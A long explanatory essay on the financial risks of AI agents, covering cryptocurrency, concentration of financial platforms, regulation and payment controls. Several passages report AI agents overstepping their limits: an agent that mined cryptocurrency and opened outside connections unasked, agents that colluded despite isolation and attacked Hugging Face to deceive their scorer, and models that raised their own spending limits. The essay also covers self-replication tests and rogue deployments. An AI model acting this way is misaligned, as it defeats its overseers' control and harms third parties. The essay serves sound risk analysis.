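Contracts that pay automatically could make it easier for an agent to find suppliers and accomplices. When payment is guaranteed, the person doing the job doesn't need to trust the customer or even know that the customer is an AI. The suppliers would include criminals and perhaps honest companies that rent out computers.

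Marino and Juels conclude that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, the term developers use for abilities that suggest a model could cause great harm. They list what an agent might buy with it, including computing power to run copies of itself, disinformation, stolen passwords and weapons. But nearly every agent that can write programs would probably pass a test of whether it can use a blockchain, so developers couldn't use such a test to identify the dangerous ones. Testing how much an agent can earn and what it does with the money would be more useful.

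### Would ordinary money do the same?

Marino and Juels claim that these three routes to harm don't arise when agents use ordinary money. Their claim is strongest for autonomy. An instant bank payment can be as final as a blockchain transfer, but the receiving bank can still refuse the next payment and close the account. The customer would then have to pass another bank's checks to open a new account, while the owner of a blockchain wallet can open another wallet in seconds.

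The argument that cryptocurrency gives an agent anonymity is weaker. A bank knows the name on an account but not always who is giving the instructions, as several US banks found in 2026 when agents logged in with customers' passwords. A public ledger keeps a permanent record of every transfer, which police don't have for cash. Marino and Juels accept that this record can help investigators identify the people behind the addresses. Ordinary money can therefore hide that an agent is paying, though cryptocurrency is better at hiding whose money it is.

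Smart contracts' automatic payments add little to lawful purchases, since many websites will sell to anyone with a working card and some freelance marketplaces hold the customer's payment until the work is done. Smart contracts help most with illegal deals, because the parties can't go to court if one of them cheats. Even then, if the job happened away from the blockchain, the contract needs outside information about whether it was done, and whoever provides that information may be wrong or refuse to cooperate.

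Marino and Juels also acknowledge exceptions to their four properties. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can block some payments, Ethereum users have reversed transactions at least once, and programmers can build an emergency stop into a contract. Marino and Juels accept that these exceptions would make the harms milder, and most of the defences they propose rely on them. They also concede that better training may make agents safe enough that the danger is small.

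A more basic objection is that AI agents would only be committing crimes that people already commit on blockchains. In 2020, people launched Forsage, a pyramid scheme that ran on smart contracts. US regulators charged 11 people in 2022 and said the scheme had raised more than $300 million. Marino and Juels reply that agents also have properties of their own: they can work on a huge scale, they make mistakes, and they may pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them.

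That reply better supports the claim that agents amplify existing harms than the claim that they create a "categorically new" one. If a person could have launched the same contract, an agent that launches many of them has made a known crime easier to commit. The reply is more convincing when nobody controls the system, because regulators would have to find every computer it rents to shut it down.

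Denton, by contrast, argues that access to money could make AI agents easier to stop. He says a few large companies, such as card networks and clearing banks, can see payments and block them. If agents come to depend on these companies, cutting the agents off could work as a "kill switch". He thinks that AI systems without financial access can't act on a meaningful scale in today's economy. He also thinks cryptocurrency doesn't entirely remove this control, because most hiring and buying still involves ordinary money, so an agent would have to convert its coins at an exchange.

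Both arguments can be right about different systems. If an agent pays its bills through a bank, the authorities can try to stop it by cutting off its money, so a regulated account may be safer than a wallet. But the bank has to know which account belongs to the agent, and small payments for one or two chips would be easy to miss among millions of others. Cutting off the money also would not stop a system that gets its computing for free.

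### What AI systems can do

The best evidence on whether a model could copy itself and keep the copies running comes from *RepliBench*, a test designed by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on a new computer, and keeping it there for a long time.

According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these groups. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and staying in place. Obtaining money may therefore be one of the easier steps, and a well-funded system could still fail because its software crashed or a provider closed its account.

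UK AISI tested the steps separately, so a 60% average doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape. A system with a 60% chance at each of four stages, and no second attempts, would complete all four only 13% of the time. Real systems could try again, which raises the chance, but each failure might also alert someone. The tests used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. UK AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes every task could complete the whole sequence, and it thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

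Identity checks were one obstacle for the five models in the original *RepliBench* study. The models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled with the "know your customer" checks that banks and other financial companies use. This gives some support to Marino and Juels, since an agent can open its own wallet without passing such a check. It also supports Denton, because the checks hindered the models, as he expects.

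These results only run to summer 2025 and don't show whether an agent could support itself. Later evidence on earning money is mixed. Anthropic's shop agent largely stopped losing money only after people helped it. Agents that searched new smart contracts for flaws made a simulated profit of $109 per flaw, so a system would need to find about 13 a month to pay for one chip at $2 an hour. None of these tests required an agent to cover its own running costs for months with real earnings.

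A system may not need to rent computers. In the Palisade experiment, published in May 2026, models broke into vulnerable machines and started working copies of an open-weight model there. Claude and GPT models copied Qwen because they have no access to their own weights. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out that the test measured ability, not inclination, because the researchers had instructed the models to do this.

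The researchers had also made the target machines vulnerable on purpose. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using such agents than about AI acting on its own. A system that can break into computers like this could, with money, rent them instead. Renting would probably be more reliable, because the owner of a hacked computer would want to remove the intruder, while a cloud provider wants to keep a paying customer.

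### Do AI systems seek money unprompted?

Alibaba researchers reported the clearest case of an agent pursuing money without instructions. In *Let It Flow* (2025), Weixun Wang and colleagues trained an agent called ROME through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptocurrency mining, the use of computing power to earn new coins.

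The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured system. But the alerts recurred irregularly over several training runs, so the team compared the alert times with the agent's records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that it had started the actions itself. It had diverted some of the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency. In another instance, it had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the company's defences. The agent had not been asked to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

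Marino and Juels say that the agent opened hidden connections "in order to mine crypto", but Wang and colleagues report the connection and the mining as separate observations. They don't say how much the agent mined or whose wallet would have received the coins. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent can start a money-making activity unasked, but weak evidence that it had any use for the money. The agent may have been repeating something it had learned from code written by people. Wang and colleagues responded by building training examples in which an agent is tempted to breach security but chooses a safe course.

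Agents can also exceed their authority while trying to do their job. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm the purchase, a step meant to protect the user.

A much more serious case in July 2026 had no financial motive either. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, including some running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records.

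According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check their methods, so they looked for ways to deceive it. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

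Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long records, so some details may be wrong.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, traces behaviour like this to training, in which developers reward models for convincing them a problem is solved and models learn to use whatever is available. On this view, a system might take extra computing power or money because it helps to finish a task, even if the system has no wish to survive or become rich. Most agents have tasks, so this motive could be far more common than a hidden plan to escape.

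METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. The companies could redact non-public information and withdraw without explanation, so outsiders can't check all the evidence.

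A rogue deployment inside an AI company could use the company's own computers, as the agents in both the Alibaba and Hugging Face cases did. A spending limit would not have stopped the agents in either case. But relying on OpenAI's computers restricted the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, although METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once. If the agents had rented their own computers, they might have continued. Renting one chip for each of the 700 agents at $2 an hour would have cost $33,600 a day. They would also have needed to obtain a model to run on those chips, because OpenAI doesn't sell the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol.

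## Who gains control if a few systems move most of the money?

AI agents that still obey their owners may get access to far more money than a system that has escaped its owner, because people and companies will give it to them, whereas an escaped system has to earn or steal it. If most of these agents come from a few companies, a mistake or a deliberate choice at one of those companies could affect a large part of the economy.

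Control could become concentrated in three ways. Many firms might depend on one model or cloud provider, so its failure would stop them all. Many customers might let one company's agents direct their money, so whoever can change the agents could redirect the money. A few owners might set the goals of agents that manage a large share of loans and investments, which would give those owners power even if the software never failed.

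### Many firms, few suppliers

A bank that uses AI often rents computers from a cloud provider and reaches a model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships firms reported in the 2026 survey of UK financial firms. The three largest providers of model APIs accounted for 54%.

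| Measure | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |
| Three largest model providers | 44% | 54% |
| AI systems supplied by another company | About 33% | 39% |

The 2024 figures come from the Bank of England's previous survey. Concentration has probably increased since then, but the mix of firms and some of the questions changed between surveys, which may account for part of the measured increase.

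The 54% is also a share of relationships rather than money, so a supplier that runs a bank's payment agents may count no more than one that drafts an insurer's emails. The figure doesn't show how those relationships are divided among the three model providers either. The largest must have at least 18%, but it could have far more.

Counting suppliers can make firms look safer than they are. Suppose a bank uses two models from different companies, and each is unavailable for nine hours a year. If the failures are independent, both are down at once for about 33 seconds a year. But if both run on the same cloud, and that cloud causes three of each model's nine hours of downtime, the bank has no working model for at least three hours a year. Form3, which supplies payment technology to banks, tries to avoid this by running on several clouds at once, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names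 five new UK CTPs*.

Many firms in the UK survey described their cloud providers as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one. Firms also know less about the AI systems they buy than the ones they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for their own systems, but only 24% did for systems from outside suppliers. Those suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business.

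The simplest failure is an outage. If a model stops responding, the agents that depend on it stop paying invoices. A firm that has kept enough trained staff can pay them by hand, but one that has replaced those staff has to wait. A supplier may also cause an outage on purpose, as a precaution. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, points out that shutting down a shared service in this way could disrupt several firms at once, just as a break-in at the supplier could. Switching off a faulty agent therefore causes disruption of its own, which grows with the number of firms that use it.

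### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to computers running its Falcon software. Falcon works deep inside Windows to detect attacks, so when it tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

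Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, including more than $1.1 billion in banking. The total is over five times California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, although lost business may not count as lost property under the law. Stock exchanges kept trading and no bank failed.

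CrowdStrike's customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon, but that setting didn't apply to data files, which the company sent to everyone at once. Firms that use AI models have a similar problem. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that participants in a workshop on concentration noted firms' limited control over their vendors' updates, which could create correlated risk. Some AI companies let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, but the companies eventually retire that version.

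A bad model update could be harder to notice than the computer crashes, because the agents might keep running but do their job slightly worse. Suppose 500 firms each have an agent that pays 1,000 invoices a day, averaging $5,000. Before an update, the agents pay one fake invoice in every 100,000, and afterwards one in every 10,000. The combined loss rises from $25,000 a day to $250,000, but each firm sees only one bad payment every ten days. No single firm would have much reason to suspect the model, but someone who pooled the reports from all 500 would notice within days.

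An attacker could also corrupt an update. In 2020 hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The hackers then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine US government agencies, and nobody noticed for months. They were spying, so the case is little help in estimating how much money attackers could steal this way. But it shows that careful customers will install malicious code if it comes from a supplier they trust.

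### One platform for many people's money

A company that offers agents directly to the public could gain influence over money it doesn't own. Suppose 10 million people each give its agent access to $5,000. By changing its software, the company can change where all $50 billion goes. If the agents move 2% of the money to a different bank, that bank gains $1 billion in deposits and other banks lose the same amount.

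The company might also take fees from some sellers in return for favouring them. If each agent spends $1,000 a month on shopping and this practice raises prices by 0.5%, each user loses $5 a month, which few would notice. Together, users lose $50 million a month, or $600 million a year. Search engines and shopping sites already sell prominent positions, but their users can see the other results, while the user of a shopping agent may see only the receipt.

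UK regulators have started to address this. According to Legal 500, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on 30 October 2026. They asked businesses that offer personal agents to consider how they disclose commercial interests that influence recommendations. They also said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

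A dominant platform could also decide who gets paid at all. Payment companies have already used this power without AI. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret US diplomatic messages. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Visa's local partner had broken its contract and had to process the donations again, but not until 2013, more than two years later. The "kill switch" that Denton hopes payment companies could use against rogue agents is hard to separate from this power, because a company could cut off an unpopular customer in the same way.

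No company is known to direct the public's money through agents on this scale yet, and banks that block outside agents make it harder for one to start. The figures above therefore only illustrate how small changes add up. A platform's power would also depend on how easily its users could leave. Switching agents would be much harder if users had to set up every account and payment again than if the new agent could read the old one's records and permissions.

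### BlackRock's Aladdin

Asset managers, which invest other people's savings, already share a platform. BlackRock, the largest of them, built a system called Aladdin to track its investments and risks, and sells access to other firms. Aladdin shows a manager what each portfolio holds and estimates how much the portfolio might lose in events such as a rise in interest rates. It also checks trades against the client's rules and helps to process them. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that about a third of Aladdin's 240 clients alone had $21.6 trillion of assets on the platform. Its users included Vanguard and State Street, BlackRock's biggest rivals.

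So fierce competitors are willing to depend on the same software, and even to buy it from one another. If Aladdin failed during market turmoil, many of them would struggle at the same time to see their risks. If it underestimated a risk, many might miss it, which could contribute to the kind of simultaneous selling that regulators fear from similar trading agents.

But BlackRock doesn't control the $21.6 trillion. A manager at Vanguard can disagree with Aladdin's estimate and buy the bond anyway. Two firms can also draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate, because one invests for people about to retire and the other for people in their twenties. Adding up the assets on a platform shows how many firms an outage could affect, but not who decides what happens to the money.

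That would change if managers let agents on a shared platform choose the trades and stopped employing people who could choose differently. One test would be whether a firm could still run its portfolios for a month with the agents switched off. This would be better than measuring how often managers overrule the agents, since they may rarely do so because the advice is good.

### The power to set an agent's goals

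Whoever sets the goals of agents that lend or invest can affect people who have never used those agents. Suppose a restaurant owner applies for a loan at five banks that each reject 40% of applicants like her. If the banks judge her independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 1%. If all five use the same agent with the same goal, the chance is 40%, and applying to more than one of them no longer helps her.

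Banks using the same agent could still give it different goals, so the danger is greatest if most of them keep the supplier's default settings. The supplier might then set its agents to avoid lending to an industry for a good reason, such as rising losses, or because a government or a large shareholder asked it to. Either way, one private company would have made a credit decision that once took hundreds of loan officers.

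Shareholder voting is already more concentrated than lending. Shareholders vote on who runs a company, and funds usually vote on behalf of their savers. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about 25% of the votes at the largest US companies. The three firms gained this influence without AI agents, mainly because savers wanted cheap funds. Agents could make the influence easier to use. A small team can't study thousands of companies in detail, but agents could apply their owner's goals to every vote and investment. They would also be less likely than human employees to refuse an order, resign or speak to a journalist.

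### Losing influence without a disaster

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the future even if no AI system ever seizes it. They reason that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can put pressure on them by striking, shopping elsewhere or withholding support.

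If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work, competition will push companies to use them. A fund whose staff review every trade may lose clients to one whose agents trade without review. As machines do more of the work, wages make up a smaller share of the economy, and what ordinary people want to buy has less effect on what companies produce. Governments begin to depend more on taxes from AI businesses than from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers often pay less attention to citizens because they don't need to tax them.

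People might try to correct this by voting for new rules. But the businesses that gained economic power could spend some of it on lobbying and the media, so people who lose economic influence also find it harder to keep political influence. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people might eventually be unable to reverse the process and might even lose the resources they need to live.

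Access to money matters to this argument because an agent that only advises leaves the final decision to a person. When agents also choose the supplier, set the wage and approve the loan, fewer decisions depend on what any person wants. This appears to have barely begun, since only about 2% of firms in the UK survey gave agents broad autonomy. Kulveit and colleagues rely mostly on reasoning and historical comparisons, because nobody has yet observed an economy that doesn't need human workers.

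Legal systems don't let an AI agent own property, so its profits go to a person, a company or a government. Someone who lets an agent manage their pension is therefore arguably no more powerless than someone who leaves it to a fund manager. That argument works for people with large pensions, but share ownership is concentrated. The richest tenth of US households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, while the poorest half own about 1%. Most people's income comes from work, so they would be excluded if only owners had influence, unless governments spread the ownership or the profits more widely. Even owners might rarely use their control if overruling the agents usually lost them money.

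Competition also offers some protection. If a platform overcharges its users, rivals have a reason to offer a better one, and open-weight models make it cheaper for them to start. This limits the power of any single company. But competition also pushes every fund to remove the staff who slow it down, so people may make fewer and fewer of the decisions even if customers have an excellent choice of agents.

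The third reply relies on law. Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee argued in November 2026 that although agents may bring a "new age of delegation", delegation is old, and so is the risk that whoever acts for you has different aims. Legal 500 reports that he stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and did not call for new regulations. Shareholders already rely on managers they can't watch all day, and the law lets them sue or replace them. Lawmakers could go further by requiring a person to approve certain loans or by breaking up a dominant platform.

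Law is probably the best of the three replies because it can change the requirements for every competitor at once. But it works only if lawmakers act while people can still take the work back. If a country began requiring human approval for loans when its banks no longer had anyone able to judge them, the approvers might have little choice but to accept the agent's recommendations.

### How far regulators can reach

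The UK and the European Union have both given financial regulators some power over technology suppliers. In the UK, section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). The regulators' rules were ready in January 2025 but applied to no company for the next 18 months. In April 2026, Bruce reported that Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, had complained that the powers were "sitting unused".

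The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported on 17 November that the total had risen to nine. The additions are BlackRock, Bloomberg, the payment technology suppliers Bottomline and Form3, and Broadridge, which helps firms process trades. BlackRock's statement on its designation referred to Aladdin, according to The Paypers.

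None of the nine mainly develops AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds, so the rules may cover some AI services indirectly. Breeden told the Treasury Committee in April that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The committee had asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. Of these, the Treasury had designated only the cloud providers by late November.

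A government plan published in July calls for regulators to assess "critical AI and cloud providers", according to *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a summary by the trade body techUK. techUK thinks this could eventually include the developers of the most advanced models. The plan also proposes a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would check AI suppliers against agreed standards, so that every bank wouldn't have to investigate the same model.

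Designated companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Regulators can also demand information, assess how well a company would cope with disruption and make further rules for it, according to the Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). However, the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight covers only the resilience of the services these companies provide to UK financial firms. The firms remain responsible for choosing suppliers and planning for a supplier's failure.

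In November 2025, European regulators designated 19 critical technology providers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January of that year. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg among them. That list, too, included no company that mainly develops AI models. Regulators can inspect these providers and fine those that refuse to cooperate. They can recommend changes but can't directly order them. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using a provider that ignores the risks.

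Both regimes are best suited to preventing another outage like CrowdStrike's. They would do much less about a platform that works reliably but quietly favours certain sellers, or an owner who tells lending agents to avoid an industry, because neither is a failure of resilience. A company that offers agents only to the public might fall outside both regimes because it supplies no service to banks, even if its agents move billions of dollars between banks.

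Competition and consumer law can apply to some of these cases. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October that he wanted to make full use of these existing powers before asking for new ones. But he noted that AI tools that give general financial information, without a personal recommendation, currently fall outside financial regulation. He said it was for society and Parliament to decide whether to extend the rules to them.

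## Which limits on agents would contain the losses?

Supervising technology suppliers can make it less likely that many agents fail at once, but it doesn't limit the losses if they do. The size of those losses depends on the checks between an agent's decision and the transfer, and on whether anyone can stop or undo the transfer. If nobody can, the law or a contract determines who bears the loss.

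### Keeping the decision apart from the payment

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent turns its owner's goal into a specific order, such as to pay a named shop $84 for a pump. In the authorisation layer, software checks the order against the owner's permission, the bank's limits and legal requirements such as sanctions lists. It then approves the order, rejects it or returns it to the agent for revision. In the settlement layer, a payment system carries out the approved order exactly as written.

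Davidovic and Tourpe want AI to make decisions only in the first layer. The other two, authorisation and settlement, should follow fixed rules, so that the same order always gets the same result and an auditor or a court can establish why a payment went through. An AI model can still warn the authorisation layer that a payment looks like fraud, but a fixed rule decides what happens next. They accept that agents could do some work in the settlement layer too, though this would reduce legal certainty.

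Payments should have all three layers, but many don't yet. An agent that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet has no separate authorisation layer unless someone programs one into the wallet.

An agent can also get around fixed rules without meaning any harm. If the software rejects a $120 order because the limit is $100, the agent may split it into two $60 payments, which will pass unless the software also tracks the agent's total spending. Even with that check, a million orders that each pass every test can together drain a bank. Davidovic and Tourpe note that the risk then shifts from single payments to the behaviour of the whole system.

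### One purchase through a spending mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for the authorisation layer, records a user's permission in digitally signed spending mandates. Each signature is made with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes a limit from $100 to $1,000 after the user has signed, the check fails.

In the version that Google published in September 2025, buying the pump while the user is away works roughly like this:

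1. The user asks for a pump that costs no more than $100. The agent's software writes an "intent mandate" with the request, the price limit and an expiry date, and the user signs it on their phone.
2. The agent finds a pump for $84. The shop signs an offer that states the item, price and delivery details, so it can't raise the price later.
3. The shop and the company that stores the user's payment details check the signatures, the expiry date and the price. If the shop doubts that the pump matches the request, it can ask the user to confirm.
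4. A "payment mandate" tells the card network and the user's bank that an agent was involved and that the user was absent. The bank makes its usual fraud checks and can still refuse.

If the user is present, they see the shop's final offer and sign that instead, which leaves the agent much less to interpret.

These checks confirm that the user gave permission and that the order is within it. They can't detect whether a dishonest seller influenced the agent's choice beforehand, as happened in the *Whispers of Wealth* experiment.

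Mandates are more useful when something has gone wrong. Fortune (2026) describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop's record shows an order from the customer's account, the agent company's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment company's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. If the shop and the payment company had been required to see signed permission to buy before accepting the order, they would have refused it.

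### Checking who sent the agent

A mandate doesn't help if the agent logs in as the customer. In his November 2026 speech, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said major banks were already seeing customers' accounts accessed by agents whose authority the banks could not verify. According to Infobae, he did not name the banks or say how many incidents there had been.

Barr asked for four controls: strict authentication, explicit proof of consent for each action, technical limits on what an agent can do, and rules that make agents respect norms and values. Requiring consent for each action would rule out much of what people want from an agent. Someone whose agent makes 20 small purchases a day would get 20 requests for consent, and would probably soon approve them without reading. Breeden thinks relying on a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic.

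Alternatively, the agent can have its own login, which lets it see the balance and pay up to a limit. The customer can cancel that login without changing their password. An industry speaker quoted by American Banker urged banks to route all agents through a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest that regulators consider "know your agent" requirements, which would link each financial agent's verified identity to a legal entity. Visa and Mastercard are working on registration and digital signatures for the same purpose.

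Verification works best against impostors and does little against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has its real identity and its owner's permission.

### What each limit can stop

| Limit | Error | Theft | Herding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Limits the loss from one agent | Limits the loss per account, but a thief can target many accounts | Does little if many agents act together |
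| Human approval | Catches unusual orders if someone reads them | Helps if the person can recognise a false payee | Too slow, and people may panic too |
| Delay | Gives the owner time to cancel | Keeps the money within reach for longer | Slows a run, but can make people rush to leave first |
| Reversible payment | Returns the money if the recipient still has it or a bank covers it | Works until the thief moves the money on | Does little, since most of the transfers are lawful |
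| Freeze | Rarely needed | Works if it comes before the thief moves the money | Can increase panic by trapping other people's money |

A spending limit works only if the agent can't change it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most of the AI models they tested could raise their own spending limits, BTC-ECHO reports. Changing a limit should therefore require a login that the agent can't use.

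Human approval can quickly take up a lot of staff time. If a company's agents make 10,000 payments a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. If only the 2% of payments above $1,000 need approval, one person can review them in 100 minutes. But a thief who knows the threshold can send many payments of $999, so the company also needs a limit on total unapproved spending.

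Davidovic and Tourpe point out that waiting for approval can delay a payment, which can leave another part of the business short of cash or make a hedge, a trade meant to offset a risk, less effective. They also warn that human approval isn't enough when many failures happen within a short time, which is when the losses would be largest.

Delays are most useful for payments to someone new. If an owner checks the account every evening and payments to new payees must wait 24 hours, the owner has a chance to cancel each one before it leaves. The agent can still pay existing payees, such as the electricity company, immediately. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

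Reversible payments protect buyers best, but they expose sellers to false complaints. In a market crash, reversibility can also discourage the traders who might stop it by buying shares at very low prices. They have less reason to take that risk if the exchange may cancel their purchases once prices recover.

### One million small caps

Suppose one million people each let an agent spend up to $500 a day. Each owner can lose at most $500 a day. But if the agents share a flaw that makes them all pay the wrong person, they can send $500 million in one day and more than $1 billion by the third without any agent exceeding its cap.

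total that can leave each day = number of agents × daily cap per agent

Lowering the cap to $50 would reduce the daily total to $50 million, but then no agent could buy the $84 pump. A limit on the combined total works better. If the agents normally spend $20 each, or a combined $20 million a day, the company that runs them could refuse further payments once the total reached $60 million. With the shared flaw, 120,000 agents would send their $500 before the limit stopped the rest, so the loss would be $60 million instead of $500 million. But the other 880,000 owners couldn't make even genuine purchases through their agents for the rest of the day.

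A combined limit is harder to set when no single company sees all the payments. If the million accounts are spread evenly over 20 banks, each bank sees at most $25 million leave, which may not look alarming. A payment system that serves all 20 could add up the agents' payments, but only if each one is labeled as made by an agent. AP2's payment mandate provides such a label to card networks and banks. Instant transfers and wallet payments would need a similar label.

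Individual caps offer weak protection against herding because they limit how much money each agent can move, but not whether all the agents move it in the same direction. Withdrawals totaling $500 million could exhaust a small bank's cash, although share sales of that size would be small for the US market as a whole.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

Stock markets already have limits on single firms and on the whole market. Under the market access rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker that gives customers or its own traders direct access to an exchange must check their orders automatically before they reach the exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself. The rule applies whether a person, a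 simple program or an AI agent wrote the order.

The SEC's market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, and the SEC later found that the firm had broken it. A legal requirement therefore contains losses only to the extent that firms install effective checks. Even good checks work like individual caps and don't limit total orders across brokers, because each broker checks only its own.

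Circuit breakers apply to all traders. US exchanges halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is late in the day. If it falls 20%, they close until the next trading day. Regulators lowered these thresholds after the flash crash of 2010, when the market fell almost far enough to trigger the old ones. They also introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast.

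The 7% threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts worked as intended and calmed the market. But on three of the four days, the index closed lower than when trading stopped. A halt gives people time to think and find cash, but it doesn't remove the reason prices were falling.

A badly designed halt can make a crash worse. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall, followed by closure for the day after a 7% fall. Once the first halt ended, investors had reason to sell before the second one closed the market. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after it opened, and the authorities suspended the system that evening. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US thresholds.

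Breeden has raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch, which could be harder to design. A circuit breaker reacts to prices, so it works even if nobody knows who is causing the fall. A kill switch aimed only at AI agents would need a way to identify their orders. In its response to the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance, JPMorgan Chase recommended that firms be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software. Without that information, regulators would have to halt all trading to stop the agents.

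Switching off the agents could also worsen a sell-off by removing buyers. Suppose traders want to sell $1 billion of shares and others want to buy $600 million, so sell orders exceed buy orders by $400 million. Agents placed 30% of the sell orders and 60% of the buy orders. If a regulator switches them off, $700 million of sell orders and $240 million of buy orders remain, and the gap grows to $460 million. Some of the agents may also have been managing hedges, and switching them off would expose their owners to the losses those hedges were meant to prevent.

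Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a central kill switch for payments could also become a single point of failure, and that an attacker who gained control of it could stop honest payments. They recommend dividing control of the switch among several institutions, recording who uses it, and responding in steps. A bank might first lower its agents' caps, then block payments to new recipients, and stop all agent payments only if those steps failed.

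Cryptocurrency markets have no common circuit breaker. An exchange can pause its own trading, but traders can continue to sell elsewhere.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the world's largest economies. On 15 October 2026 it published the final version of 12 recommended practices for financial firms that use AI. Four concern how a firm's leaders govern its AI, and eight cover an AI system from selection to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

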